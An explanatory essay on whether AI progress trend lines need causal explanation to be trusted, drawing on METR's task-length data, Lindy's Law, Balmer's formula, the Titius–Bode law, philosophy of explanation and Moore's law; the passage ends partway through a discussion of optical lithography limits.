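# Do AI trend lines need a causal explanation to be trusted?

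## Trend lines, their drivers and the two positions

A trend line is a curve that a forecaster fits to past values of a quantity and extends into the future. AI forecasters rely heavily on trend lines because several measures of AI progress have grown at a roughly constant percentage rate for years and nobody has a settled theory of why. A trend's drivers are the inputs whose growth helps produce it, such as investment, chips, research effort and data. Some forecasters think a line with a long record should be trusted until it breaks. Others first ask what its drivers are and how long they can keep growing.

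### From data points to a forecast

A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate makes an ever steeper curve on an ordinary plot. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000), it makes a straight line, because its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. So the forecaster takes natural logarithms of the data, finds the straight line closest to the points, and divides the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) by the line's slope to get the doubling time. The forecaster can then extend the line by counting doublings.

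Suppose a quantity stood at 3 in January 2020 and at 96 in January 2025. It grew 32-fold, which is five doublings in 60 months, so its doubling time is 12 months. If it keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 3,072 in January 2030. But real data are noisy, and a fit might just as well have given a doubling time of 10 months or 14. The 2030 forecast would then be 6,144 or about 1,870, roughly a threefold difference.

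*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a typical AI trend line. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, in human working time. The paper keeps the ten models out of 32 with "gpt" in their names, fits a line to the logarithms of their task lengths against dates from February 2019 to November 2025, and extends it to the end of 2030. The only input is the date, with no variables for chips, money or researchers.

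A close fit to past points is also weaker evidence than it looks. METR's line has a doubling time of seven months and an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounts for 98% of the variation in the logged data. But in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and later flattens, to 15 of the same models. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's line. The sigmoid was steepest in June 2025, so by their fit the slowdown had already begun. They concede that the comparison is unfair. Their curve has an extra parameter, and they minimised errors in the raw values, where the last few large numbers dominate, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms.

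An out-of-sample test would settle such a dispute: fit each curve to the early data only, then score it on the later data. Ge and colleagues had too few models to hold any back, and they noted that METR's fit was in-sample too. They also said that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The next model to appear after their analysis did not follow the flattening curve. That was an out-of-sample test, though a weak one because it added only one data point. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) puts their curve first in a list of slowdowns that forecasters had called too early.

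### The case for trusting the record

Forecasters often describe reliance on a line's record as taking the outside view. The term comes from 1993 work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Dan Lovallo. It originally meant looking at how similar past situations turned out instead of reasoning from the details of the case (see the reference entry *Inside vs. outside view*). Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that people had come to apply it to many other practices, including trend extrapolation. A forecaster who extends one line has only a single case to work with, rather than the frequency they could get from knowing how a hundred comparable trends ended. In the broad sense, the outside view is forecasting from the record of a trend or of similar cases without modelling what produces the trend. A line's default credence is the belief it gets from its record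 alone, before anyone looks into causes.

Joel Becker, who works on METR's measurements, defends giving AI trend lines high credence by default. Becker's *Straight lines on graphs* (2026) argues mostly from personal experience. It describes how people start out suspicious of extrapolating across orders of magnitude, make their own implicit guesses about what AI will do next, and then notice that the straight lines did better. Becker assumes that AI is much better at some kinds of task than at others but improves at a similar pace in all of them, doubling every three to seven months. Becker considers this assumption a helpful starting point but does not think it is literally true.

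Becker calls the post illustrative and says it does not offer much evidence. That seems right, since the post does not tally how guesses have fared against trend lines. Many people see an upward kink in METR's line around 2024, but Becker replies that about twenty effective data points are too few to tell a break in the trend from noise. For the same reason, those points cannot give much assurance that the trend has not broken.

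Alexander argues against the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", while accepting that it is true. An epidemic, for example, slows once most people have had the disease. But a trend that must eventually bend may not do so when analysts expect it to. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to flatten, but both trends continued. These examples illustrate a real bias, but Alexander picked them because the forecasters had predicted the bend too early, so they cannot show how often such predictions are wrong. The same essay includes the airspeed record, which did flatten, at about 3,500 km/h.

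### Working the Lindy calculation

Alexander falls back on Lindy's Law when nobody understands a process. This is the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it already has. If you walked past a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be very surprising, because it would mean you had happened to arrive at the end of an enormous wait. It would not be surprising if the last eruption had been ten minutes ago.

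Alexander says the current era of AI, in which developers have improved models largely by scaling them up, began in 2019, so the trend is seven years old. Under the rule, its chance of lasting at least x more years is 7/(7 + x). It therefore has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years, and a 22% chance of ending before then. Its chance of lasting another seven years is one half, and its chance of lasting another fourteen is one third. "Ending" here means changing shape, so the 22% includes the possibility that progress speeds up.

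The answer depends on the starting date, and the rule doesn't include a way to choose one. Alexander mentions GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, as another possible starting point (the essay dates it to 2017, but it came out in 2018). One could also start in 2012, when deep neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, or treat the 2024 kink as a real change and start there. The 2024 date is hard to rule out because, by Alexander's own wording, the count starts from the last time the trend changed.

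| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of ending within seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 33% |
| 2018 | 8 years | 20% | 47% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 50% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 78% |

The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two incompatible versions of the rule in *The Lindy Effect* (2023). In one, the *median* remaining life equals the present age, and the chance of surviving another x years is 7/(7 + x). In the other, the *mean* remaining life equals the present age, and the chance is the square of that fraction. Alexander states the rule in terms of averages but computes with the median version. The mean version would put the chance of an end within two years at about 40%.

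Ord also derives such a rule from uncertainty about a trend's risk of breaking. If the risk is the same every year and the forecaster considers every value up to some maximum equally likely, each year the trend survives makes the higher values less likely. The trend does not become sturdier, but the forecaster learns that it was probably sturdy all along, and in the long run this gives the median version of the rule. The derivation works only if the risk might be arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster knows that the risk exceeds some floor, the effect fades with time, and further survival stops adding reassurance. Another derivation, by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, starts from complete ignorance about the lifespan, and Ord describes it as "highly dependent on knowing exactly nothing".

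Gott's version uses the same formula. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2008) tested Gott's confidence in it by offering him bets on dogs. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and students. Under the rule, each had an even chance of reaching twice its age. For each of the six dogs older than ten, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not reach twice its age. Gott declined. By mid-2008 all six were dead, and Caves would have won every bet. People know how long dogs live, and that knowledge outweighs anything the rule can add. Caves concludes that the rule is the best bet only where no one can identify any time scale in the process, and human institutions and creations usually have several.

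Ord shows that if someone guesses that every member of a population, at every age, will last as long again as it already has, half the guesses will be too high and half too low, whatever the true lifespans. This makes the rule calibrated, but not necessarily accurate. For a seven-year-old trend, the 95% interval that Gott liked to quote runs from about nine more weeks to 273 more years.

So the calculation holds only while the forecaster knows nothing relevant. The time needed to build a chip factory and the size of data-centre budgets set the kind of time scale Caves had in mind. Alexander accepts the principle. He writes that the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand fully the process behind it, and he uses Lindy's Law only where that fails. On his account, AI is partly understood. Forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, but they are unsure how long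 researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, and they do not know why scaling works at all.

Alexander then argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should either produce a model of the dynamics or accept the Lindy default. This seems fair, but the default gives even odds that the trend will change within seven years, so anyone who extends the trend line for twenty years needs a model just as much as the sceptic does.

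### The demand for drivers

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AI Futures Project (2025), a group that forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, starts from the same METR line and raises three main complaints about what a plain extension of it omits.

The inputs (computing power, labour and data) have all been growing fast, but they will not keep growing at the same rates forever. Limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy could slow that growth soon, which would make the trend line less steep. AI systems may also already be speeding up AI research, and would do so more as they improve, which would make the line steeper.

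The remaining complaint is that a straight line on a logarithmic plot never reaches infinity. If some future system outperforms people on tasks of every length, the measured task length has to reach infinity at a finite date, so doublings would have to get easier over time. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 92% as long as the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then 7/(1 − 0.92) months, a little over seven years. At exactly 100%, the total is infinite. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing this ratio from 0.92 to 1 in the group's model, with the other default settings unchanged, moves the date of superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

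Examining the drivers can therefore raise a forecast as well as lower it, since two of the three corrections push the line up. A forecaster can also examine the drivers and still use the trend. The AI Futures Project keeps METR's trend at the centre of its model and thinks it reasonable to extend it for at least the next few years, but cites Lindy's Law as a reason not to extend it confidently for thirty years. The disagreement is over how much a *partial* understanding of the drivers should move someone away from the default.

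Some doubts apply to both camps. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* grants that steady lines often hold for another year or two, but a forecast of a line's height does not show what an AI system at that height can do. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* says that extrapolation tends to be more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, while reasoning from first principles is better for tasks that it cannot yet do.

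### What counts as having a mechanism

People who ask for the mechanism behind a trend line can be asking for different things. The least demanding request is to split the total into its inputs. Effective compute, for instance, is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better methods. If computing power grew fourfold a year and methods improved threefold, effective compute would grow twelvefold, and the two slopes would add on a logarithmic axis. This split is true by definition. It shows how much each input has contributed, but not what would happen if one of them stopped growing, because the improvement in methods might itself depend on having more computing power for experiments. Becker, in a paper with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin, assumed that it depends on this entirely, and grants that the assumption may be too strong.

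A causal model of how inputs produce outputs goes further, because it predicts how the trend would change if a driver changed. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, tries to build one for METR's line. In this model, a long task is a chain of small steps, and an AI agent fails at each step with probability p. The agent then completes n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and succeeds half the time on tasks of roughly 0.69/p steps. That is about 34 steps at a 2% failure rate and about 69 at 1%, so halving the failure rate roughly doubles the task length. Sourbut guesses that the failure rate falls by a fixed proportion each time the relevant training data double, and that developers have been increasing the data exponentially. If so, slower growth in data would mean slower growth in task length, which a line fitted to dates alone could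 not predict.

The most demanding kind of explanation is a theory of why the relation between inputs and outputs holds. Epidemiologists know how an infection passes from person to person and how many people remain susceptible, so their theory predicts both the exponential rise and its end. Sourbut has no comparable theory for the link between data and failure rates, and says so. For AI in general, there is plenty of bookkeeping, a handful of contested input-output models, and very little theory. A forecaster who requires a theory before trusting a trend line will therefore trust almost none about AI, but a decent input-output model is enough for someone who only wants to know what a chip shortage would do.

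Three claims are also easily confused: that a trend has a cause, that people know what the cause is, and that the cause will continue. A line that has held for years very probably has some cause, and it can keep holding even if nobody knows what that cause is. A defender of default credence needs only that much. Knowing the cause doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. Engineers understood well why aircraft got faster, but the speed record stopped rising when, on Alexander's account, the last type of engine reached its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

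A trend can also continue after a known driver runs out. Aircraft had already switched from propellers to turbojets by then, and the record had kept rising. Ge and colleagues describe a similar pattern in AI. In their second model, capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for base language models and one for reasoning, the later technique of training models to work through a problem before they answer. Growth in the first passes its steepest point in November 2024, and reasoning keeps the total rising after that. They prove, for a simplified version, that a product of evenly staggered sigmoids keeps climbing until the last component has passed its steepest point and then levels off. Continued AI progress then depends on another advance as large as reasoning, and they leave the question of whether one will come to people who know the field.

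The two positions do disagree here. A defender of the line can say that its record already includes several such handovers. An analyst can list only the drivers somebody has thought of, the defender can add, and so will tend to predict the end of the trend too soon. The analyst can answer that no one can tell from the record when the next driver will arrive, and that progress could stay flat for months or decades until then.

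## Balmer's formula and Bode's law: number patterns without causes

Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, and Bode's law (also called the Titius–Bode law) gives the distances of the planets from the Sun. In both cases someone found a simple numerical pattern in a few measurements and extended it to new cases without knowing what produced it. Both extensions succeeded at first. Balmer's formula kept working, and a physical theory explained it 28 years later, but Bode's law failed at Neptune. Neither pattern describes change over time, but a forecaster who extends an unexplained trend line is in much the same position as the people who first used these patterns.

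### Balmer's lines

Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, or lines. By 1885 the Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured four of them very exactly. Johann Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, looked for one number that would yield all four when multiplied by simple fractions. In *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, Balmer settled on 364.56 nanometres (nm) and the fractions 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. These look irregular, but 4/3 equals 16/12 and 9/8 equals 36/32. The numerators are then 3², 4², 5² and 6², and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator:

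wavelength = 364.56 nm × n²/(n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5, 6

The formula's largest error on these four lines was about one part in 40,000. For n = 7, it gives a line at 396.97 nm. Balmer had never heard of a line there and wondered whether the formula failed at that point. But Hagenbach, the professor who had encouraged the work, knew that the photochemist Hermann Wilhelm Vogel and the astronomer William Huggins had already measured this line and several more, and he compared their measurements with the formula.

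| n | Formula (nm) | Measured (nm) | Did Balmer use it to find the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 (Ångström) | Yes |
| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 (Ångström) | Yes |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 (Ångström) | Yes |
| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 (Ångström) | Yes |
| 7 | 396.97 | 396.9 (Vogel) | No |
| 8 | 388.86 | 388.7 (Vogel) | No |
| 9 | 383.50 | 383.4 (Vogel) | No |
| 10 | 379.75 | 379.5 (Vogel) | No |
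| 11 | 377.02 | 376.9 (Vogel) | No |

This was an out-of-sample test, even though the measurements were older than the formula. The formula's predictions for the new lines differed from the measurements by up to 0.07%, always in the same direction, and Balmer suggested that the constant might be slightly too high. These differences were no larger than the disagreements between laboratories, whose values for the n = 3 line differed by almost 0.1%.

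Balmer also listed wavelengths up to n = 17 and said that only observation could show whether the lines followed the formula that far. According to a history quoted in the blog post *magic numbers of quantum* (2011), Balmer showed in a second paper that the formula fitted all twelve hydrogen lines then known.

The Linda Hall Library notes that Balmer died in 1898 without learning why the formula worked. In 1913 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, equal to −13.6/n² electronvolts. When the electron drops from level n to level 2, the atom emits light with an energy of 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/n²). Dividing 1,240 by that energy gives the wavelength in nanometres, about 364.7 × n²/(n² − 4), so the unexplained 4 in Balmer's formula was the square of the lower level.

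### Bode's planets

Johann Titius published the planetary pattern in 1766 and Johann Bode took it up in 1772. In astronomical units (AU), where the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1, it is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^k

with k = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 alone, as if k were minus infinity.

| Body | k | Formula (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
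| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.22 | +2% |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.07 | +29% |

Titius and Bode knew six planets and saw that the place for k = 3 was empty. After William Herschel found Uranus close to the position for k = 6, Bode urged astronomers to search the gap, and in 1801 Ceres turned up there.

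Astronomers found Neptune by reasoning from a cause. Uranus had strayed from its calculated path, and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. He started by assuming a distance close to the one Bode's law gave. Although that distance was wrong, his calculation pointed observers in Berlin in the right direction, and they found the planet.

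### What could have told them apart?

In 1885 nobody could explain either pattern, so anyone who distrusted unexplained patterns would have rejected Balmer's formula along with Bode's law. Anyone who trusted every pattern that had made successful predictions would have accepted Bode's law in 1801. People could see other differences between the two patterns without knowing what caused them.

The most obvious difference is precision. Balmer's formula missed its new lines by less than a tenth of a percent, while Bode's law missed planets it already covered by up to 5%. Precise hits are harder to get by luck. If a body between Mars and Jupiter was equally likely to lie anywhere in that gap on a logarithmic scale, it had about an 8% chance of falling within 5% of Bode's figure. If the next planet after Saturn could lie anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as far out as Saturn, the chance for Uranus was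 about 12%. Two such hits would happen by luck about once in a hundred tries, so it was reasonable for astronomers to take the law seriously in 1801. Balmer had five new hits. Even if each had a one in ten chance of happening by luck, which is generous, all five would happen about once in 100,000 tries. This somewhat overstates the evidence for Balmer's formula, because any smooth curve through the first four lines would have come fairly near the fifth.

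The patterns also differed in how much freedom they allowed in fitting the data. Balmer fitted one constant to four lines, though he also searched for the form of the fraction. Bode's law has three constants and a special rule for Mercury, all chosen to suit six planets. If Mercury took the next value of k, −1, its distance would be 0.55 AU, about 40% too far. Later repairs added more freedom. In 1913 the astronomer Mary Blagg made the pattern fit Neptune by changing the ratio from 2 to about 1.73 and adding a wavy correction drawn from the observed distances. Six of the bodies in her scheme were discovered later. Four shared positions with objects she already knew, and the other two were off by about 6%.

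How far a pattern is extended also matters. Balmer's lines crowd together as n rises. The n = 17 line is at 369.7 nm, and all the later ones must fit between that and 364.56 nm. In Bode's law, each outer step nearly doubles the distance from the Sun, so the predicted step from Uranus to Neptune was about as long as the whole distance from the Sun to Uranus, and a small error in the ratio would compound. Exponential trend lines also multiply by a ratio at each step, so a small error in theirs would compound in the same way.

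All of this would have justified more confidence in Balmer's formula than in Bode's law, but nobody in 1845 could have used it to predict that Neptune would be the exception.

*Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997) reviews statisticians' attempts to work out whether Bode's law had only been lucky. In 1969 I. J. Good compared the law with planets scattered at random on a logarithmic scale and found odds of between 300 and 700 to 1 in its favour. He left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto and guessed at a fivefold penalty for doing so. Two years later Bradley Efron compared the law instead with systems in which the gaps between planets always widen outwards, and the odds fell to 8 to 5. Efron described the exercise as "fitting a three-parameter curve of uncertain form to ten points with three exceptions".

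Hayes and Tremaine thought Efron's comparison had no physical basis, and replaced it with one that did. Planets that come too close disturb each other's orbits, so the researchers generated 4,096 random nine-planet systems under each of several rules about minimum separation. With no minimum, our own system fitted a Bode-type law clearly better than the random ones. With stricter but still reasonable minimums, it fitted no better. Our system fitted better again only when they allowed one gap and let up to three planets be ignored, exceptions that earlier astronomers had designed to suit it.

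The reason is geometric. If every planet keeps other planets out of a zone that is a fixed fraction V of its distance from the Sun, tightly packed planets sit at distances with a constant ratio of (1 + V)/(1 − V). A zone of one third gives a ratio of exactly 2. Bode's law therefore had a cause, but that cause supports only the weak claim that stable systems tend to be regularly spaced, and gives no reason to expect a planet at 38.8 AU. Other proposed causes did worse. For example, the astronomer Ovenden tried to explain the spacing with a destroyed planet between Mars and Jupiter, but *Jodrell Bank and the British Astronomical Association* (2026) reports that the asteroid belt has far too little mass to be its remains.

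Planets around other stars allowed a new test of Bode's law. Bovaird and Lineweaver fitted a general version of the law, a straight line through the logarithms of the planets' orbital periods. Where a system fitted worse than ours, they added unseen planets until it fitted well. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched data from the Kepler space telescope for 97 of these predicted planets. They found five, plus one that the law had not predicted. The telescope can detect only planets that cross the face of their star, and Huang and Bakos estimated that about 33 of the 97 would do so. Some of those would be too small to see. Even so, they judged the law's predictive power "questionable".

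Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen (2014), in *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions*, then shortlisted 77 predicted planets and expected searchers to detect about 15% of them. A forecast that allows for 85% non-detections is hard to refute. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications for the search* (2020) defends the relation by comparing real systems with 900 random ones. It concludes that the real systems that fit the relation are not random, because their planets influence each other. This conclusion is compatible with Hayes and Tremaine's explanation but does not justify the precise formula.

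### Which patterns may be projected

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that a good fit to past cases cannot show which pattern to extend. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colors for emeralds first examined later. Goodman called a description projectible if its observed cases support a prediction about new ones. To choose between descriptions, he favored entrenched terms, which are those that people have a longer history of projecting.

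Balmer faced a real version of this problem, because his formula could be extended in two ways. One was to raise n, which worked. Balmer also suspected that the 4 was one case of a more general pattern, and that other lines might appear with 9 or 16 in its place. With 9, the first line would be at 364.56 × 16/7, or 833 nm, but in 1908 Friedrich Paschen found the first line of that series near 1,875 nm. The prediction failed because, according to Bohr's theory, the constant in front has to change as well, from 4 × 91.2 to 9 × 91.2. Both extensions agreed with every line known in 1885, and entrenchment could not have helped Balmer choose between them, because nobody had a history of projecting either.

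Goodman also held that only lawlike statements, not accidental truths, gain support from their instances. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that this link between lawlikeness and support needs its own argument. The distinction between lawlike and accidental statements is also hard to apply to trend lines. An exponential and an S-curve that agree up to today pose Goodman's problem of choosing between hypotheses that fit the same data, but neither is a law of nature.

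### Prediction without explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and prior conditions. They argued that a prediction has the same structure and differs only in coming before the event. If so, anyone who can predict an event from a law can also explain it.

Two standard counterexamples show that people can deduce or predict a fact without explaining it. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. Given the sun's angle, one can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the reverse, but only the first deduction explains anything, because the pole causes the shadow. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading lets people predict a storm but does not explain it, because low air pressure causes both the fall and the storm.

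Wesley Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, concluded from such cases that good predictions need not be explanations. Sailors used the moon to predict the tides long before Newton explained the connection. This helps defenders of trend lines, since a trend line, like a barometer, may forecast well without explaining what it predicts.

But a barometer stops being useful if someone pushes the needle down by hand. James Woodward based his account of explanation on this difference in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In Woodward's sense, an intervention changes one quantity in a way that could affect another only through the first. A relation is explanatory if it is invariant, meaning that it stays the same, under at least some interventions. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but the pole doesn't change if someone lengthens the shadow by, say, tilting the ground. Invariance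 comes in degrees, so a relation can hold under small changes and fail under large ones.

Bohr's theory passes this test, but Balmer's formula gives no answer. The theory implies that if the charge of the nucleus doubles, every wavelength falls to a quarter. Ionised helium, which has a single electron and twice hydrogen's nuclear charge, has a line near 469 nm, a quarter of the wavelength of Paschen's hydrogen line at 1,875 nm. Hayes and Tremaine's explanation of planetary spacing also makes a prediction of this kind. The zone a planet keeps clear grows with the cube root of its mass, so planets eight times as heavy would need about twice the separation.

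Correlations alone often cannot supply such answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that if B causes both A and C, the statistical relations among the three can be the same as if A caused B and B caused C. Changing A would affect C only in the second case.

Nancy Cartwright (1983), in *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, gives formulas like Balmer's a higher standing. She separates phenomenological laws, which describe how particular things behave, from the fundamental laws that physicists use to explain them. As Steve Clarke summarises her view, phenomenological laws can be highly confirmed without any backing from fundamental ones. Her essay *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much* adds that describing what is true differs from explaining it. Balmer's formula fits this view well, since physicists kept it after they gave up its first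 explanation, Bohr's picture of electrons in definite orbits. Cartwright still regards well-tested causal claims about concrete processes as indispensable for explaining and intervening.

### Must something stand behind a regularity?

D. M. Armstrong, in *What Is a Law of Nature?* (1983), and John Foster, in work from the same period, made a stronger demand. They argued that a long regularity with nothing to explain it would be an enormous coincidence, so the best explanation is a law or some other necessary connection. Because that connection also covers new cases, it is reasonable to expect the regularity to continue. On their view, someone who denies that anything connects the cases has no reason to think the past ones bear on the next.

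If you are certain that a coin and its tosses are fair, ten heads in a row don't change the chance of heads on the eleventh toss, which is still 50%. But if you start with a 1% suspicion that something makes the coin land heads every time, ten heads raise that suspicion to about 91%, and the chance of heads on the next toss is about 96%. Past tosses help you predict the next one only because they are evidence of something that will also affect it.

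But the natural reply to anyone who uses Armstrong and Foster's argument to demand a mechanism is that you don't need to know whether the coin has two heads, a hidden magnet or a skilled tosser. The argument only requires believing that there is some cause, and the record can justify that belief. Salmon's fig tree example is similar. Someone who has eaten several tasteless figs from a tree can sensibly warn a friend off the next one without knowing any law about figs. Armstrong could answer that the warning assumes something about the tree makes its figs tasteless, but that is a very modest assumption.

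The reply works for Balmer's formula. In 1885 it was reasonable to believe that something in hydrogen fixed the wavelengths, and to expect the next spectral line on that basis. The reply is not enough for Bode's law. An astronomer who inferred in 1801 that something caused the planets' regular spacing was right, but still went wrong about Neptune's distance, because the cause produced only rough regularity and the astronomer had projected an exact formula.

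Helen Beebee argued further, in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction* (2011), that a connection that holds only until now would explain the past regularity just as well as a permanent one. Foster's answer was that a law with an arbitrary expiry date would itself be mysterious. That is plausible for gravity, but much less so for a trend that depends on investment or factory construction, where causes commonly run out.

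### What this means for a line over time

Suppose budgets, chip supply and hiring will keep growing as they have, and a forecaster wants next year's value of some measure of AI progress. Because of Goodman's problem, the forecaster needs a reason to extend this curve rather than another that fits equally well. Armstrong and Foster would want grounds for thinking that something sustains the trend, and a long record with little scatter can provide them. For Cartwright, a well-tested description of how the measure behaves under similar conditions could be enough. None of these requirements involves identifying the cause of the trend.

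If budgets stop growing, the forecaster needs a relation between spending and progress that still holds when someone changes the spending, which is the kind of relation Woodward describes. A line fitted to dates doesn't provide one, because nobody can intervene on the date. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. A longer record from the years of growing budgets would not solve it, just as measuring a hundred more hydrogen lines would not have told Balmer where to look for helium's.

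## Moore's law and the predictions of its end

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubled every year until about 1975 and roughly every two years after that. Gordon Moore, the engineer who first plotted the trend, later broke it down into the factors behind it and concluded that one of them was about to run out. Other people have predicted the end of the law for decades, mostly too early. Both sides of the debate over whether trend lines need a causal explanation can therefore cite Moore's law as evidence.

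### Five points and a cost curve

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, for a ten-year forecast. His article, *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Moore, 1965), started from costs. Components on the same chip share the cost of the silicon and the packaging, so adding more makes each one cheaper. But a bigger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some size the wasted chips cost more than the sharing saves. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each component. That number was about 50 in 1965, and it had been doubling roughly every year.

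According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew the line through five points from 1959 to 1964, starting with a single transistor. Yearly doubling from one component in 1959 gives 64 in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975, close to Moore's forecast of 65,000. He was extending a six-year record by ten years, and by the Lindy calculation the trend would have had a 6/16, or 38%, chance of lasting that long.

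Moore also looked for anything that might stop the trend before 1975. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Ordinary engineering could reduce the share of defective chips. Heat was not a problem, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component, and smaller components could run faster on the same power per unit area.

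In 1975 the most complex chip on Moore's plot was a memory with about 32,000 components, half as many as he had forecast. Component counts had risen roughly 500-fold in ten years, which is nine doublings instead of the ten he had predicted. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore recalled that he had not expected much precision and had mainly wanted to show that the technology had a future.

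### How Moore forecast the change of slope

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth since 1959 among three sources and asked of each whether it could continue.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Moore's view of its future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | No reason to expect a change |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | At least another factor of 32 available |
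| Cleverer design | About 100 | 6.7 | At most another factor of 4 |
| All three | About 65,000 | 16 | Slower growth |

"Cleverness" meant shrinking the parts of a chip that held no components, such as the gaps that isolated one device from the next. The 1975 memory was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which packs its components side by side, so it had almost no empty area left to remove.

Larger chips and finer lines had together multiplied complexity by 640 in 16 years, or one doubling every 21 months, which Moore rounded to two years. From 32,000 components in 1975, the old trend line would have reached about 34 billion in 1995. Growth from the two remaining sources, larger chips and finer lines, would have reached about 100 million at their old rates. The biggest memory chip about to go on sale in 1995 had about 67 million transistors, so the old trend line would have been about 500 times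 too high, and the forecast from the two remaining sources too high by a factor of less than two.

Moore did get the timing wrong. He expected yearly doubling to continue until about 1980 because he knew Intel, which he had co-founded, was developing two larger CCD memories. Then engineers discovered that stray particles from the packaging material could erase stored bits. CCDs were especially vulnerable, and Intel never sold the new memories. Growth slowed at once, as his breakdown of the sources of growth had implied on its own. Moore wrote in 1995 that he should have trusted his reasoning and ignored what he called "too much information".

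Moore's causal account was modest. He extrapolated two of the three sources of growth as straight lines, and he expected electron beams or X-rays to produce the finer circuit lines, but ordinary light continued to do so for decades. Splitting the total into factors doesn't explain why each one grows, but it was enough here because Moore knew that one of them had a limit.

### Limits on paper

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, a process called optical lithography. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced confident predictions of its end back to 1977. They used a standard formula:

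smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the lens, the coating and the manufacturing process. Experts put k at about 1, the largest practical aperture at 0.167 and the shortest usable wavelength at about 0.24 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). These values gave a limit of 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 µm. The experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over during the 1980s.

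The formula was right, but two of the three numbers in it were wrong. The aperture figure assumed the margin for focusing error that chipmakers wanted, a depth of focus three times the smallest feature. Depth of focus is 0.5 × wavelength/aperture², which gives an aperture of 0.5/3. During the 1980s chipmakers learned to manage with a ratio of about one to one, which allows an aperture of 0.5, and Nikon and Canon built larger lenses. Better coatings and process control brought k down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With both the aperture and k at 0.5, the limit falls to 0.24 µm at the same wavelength.

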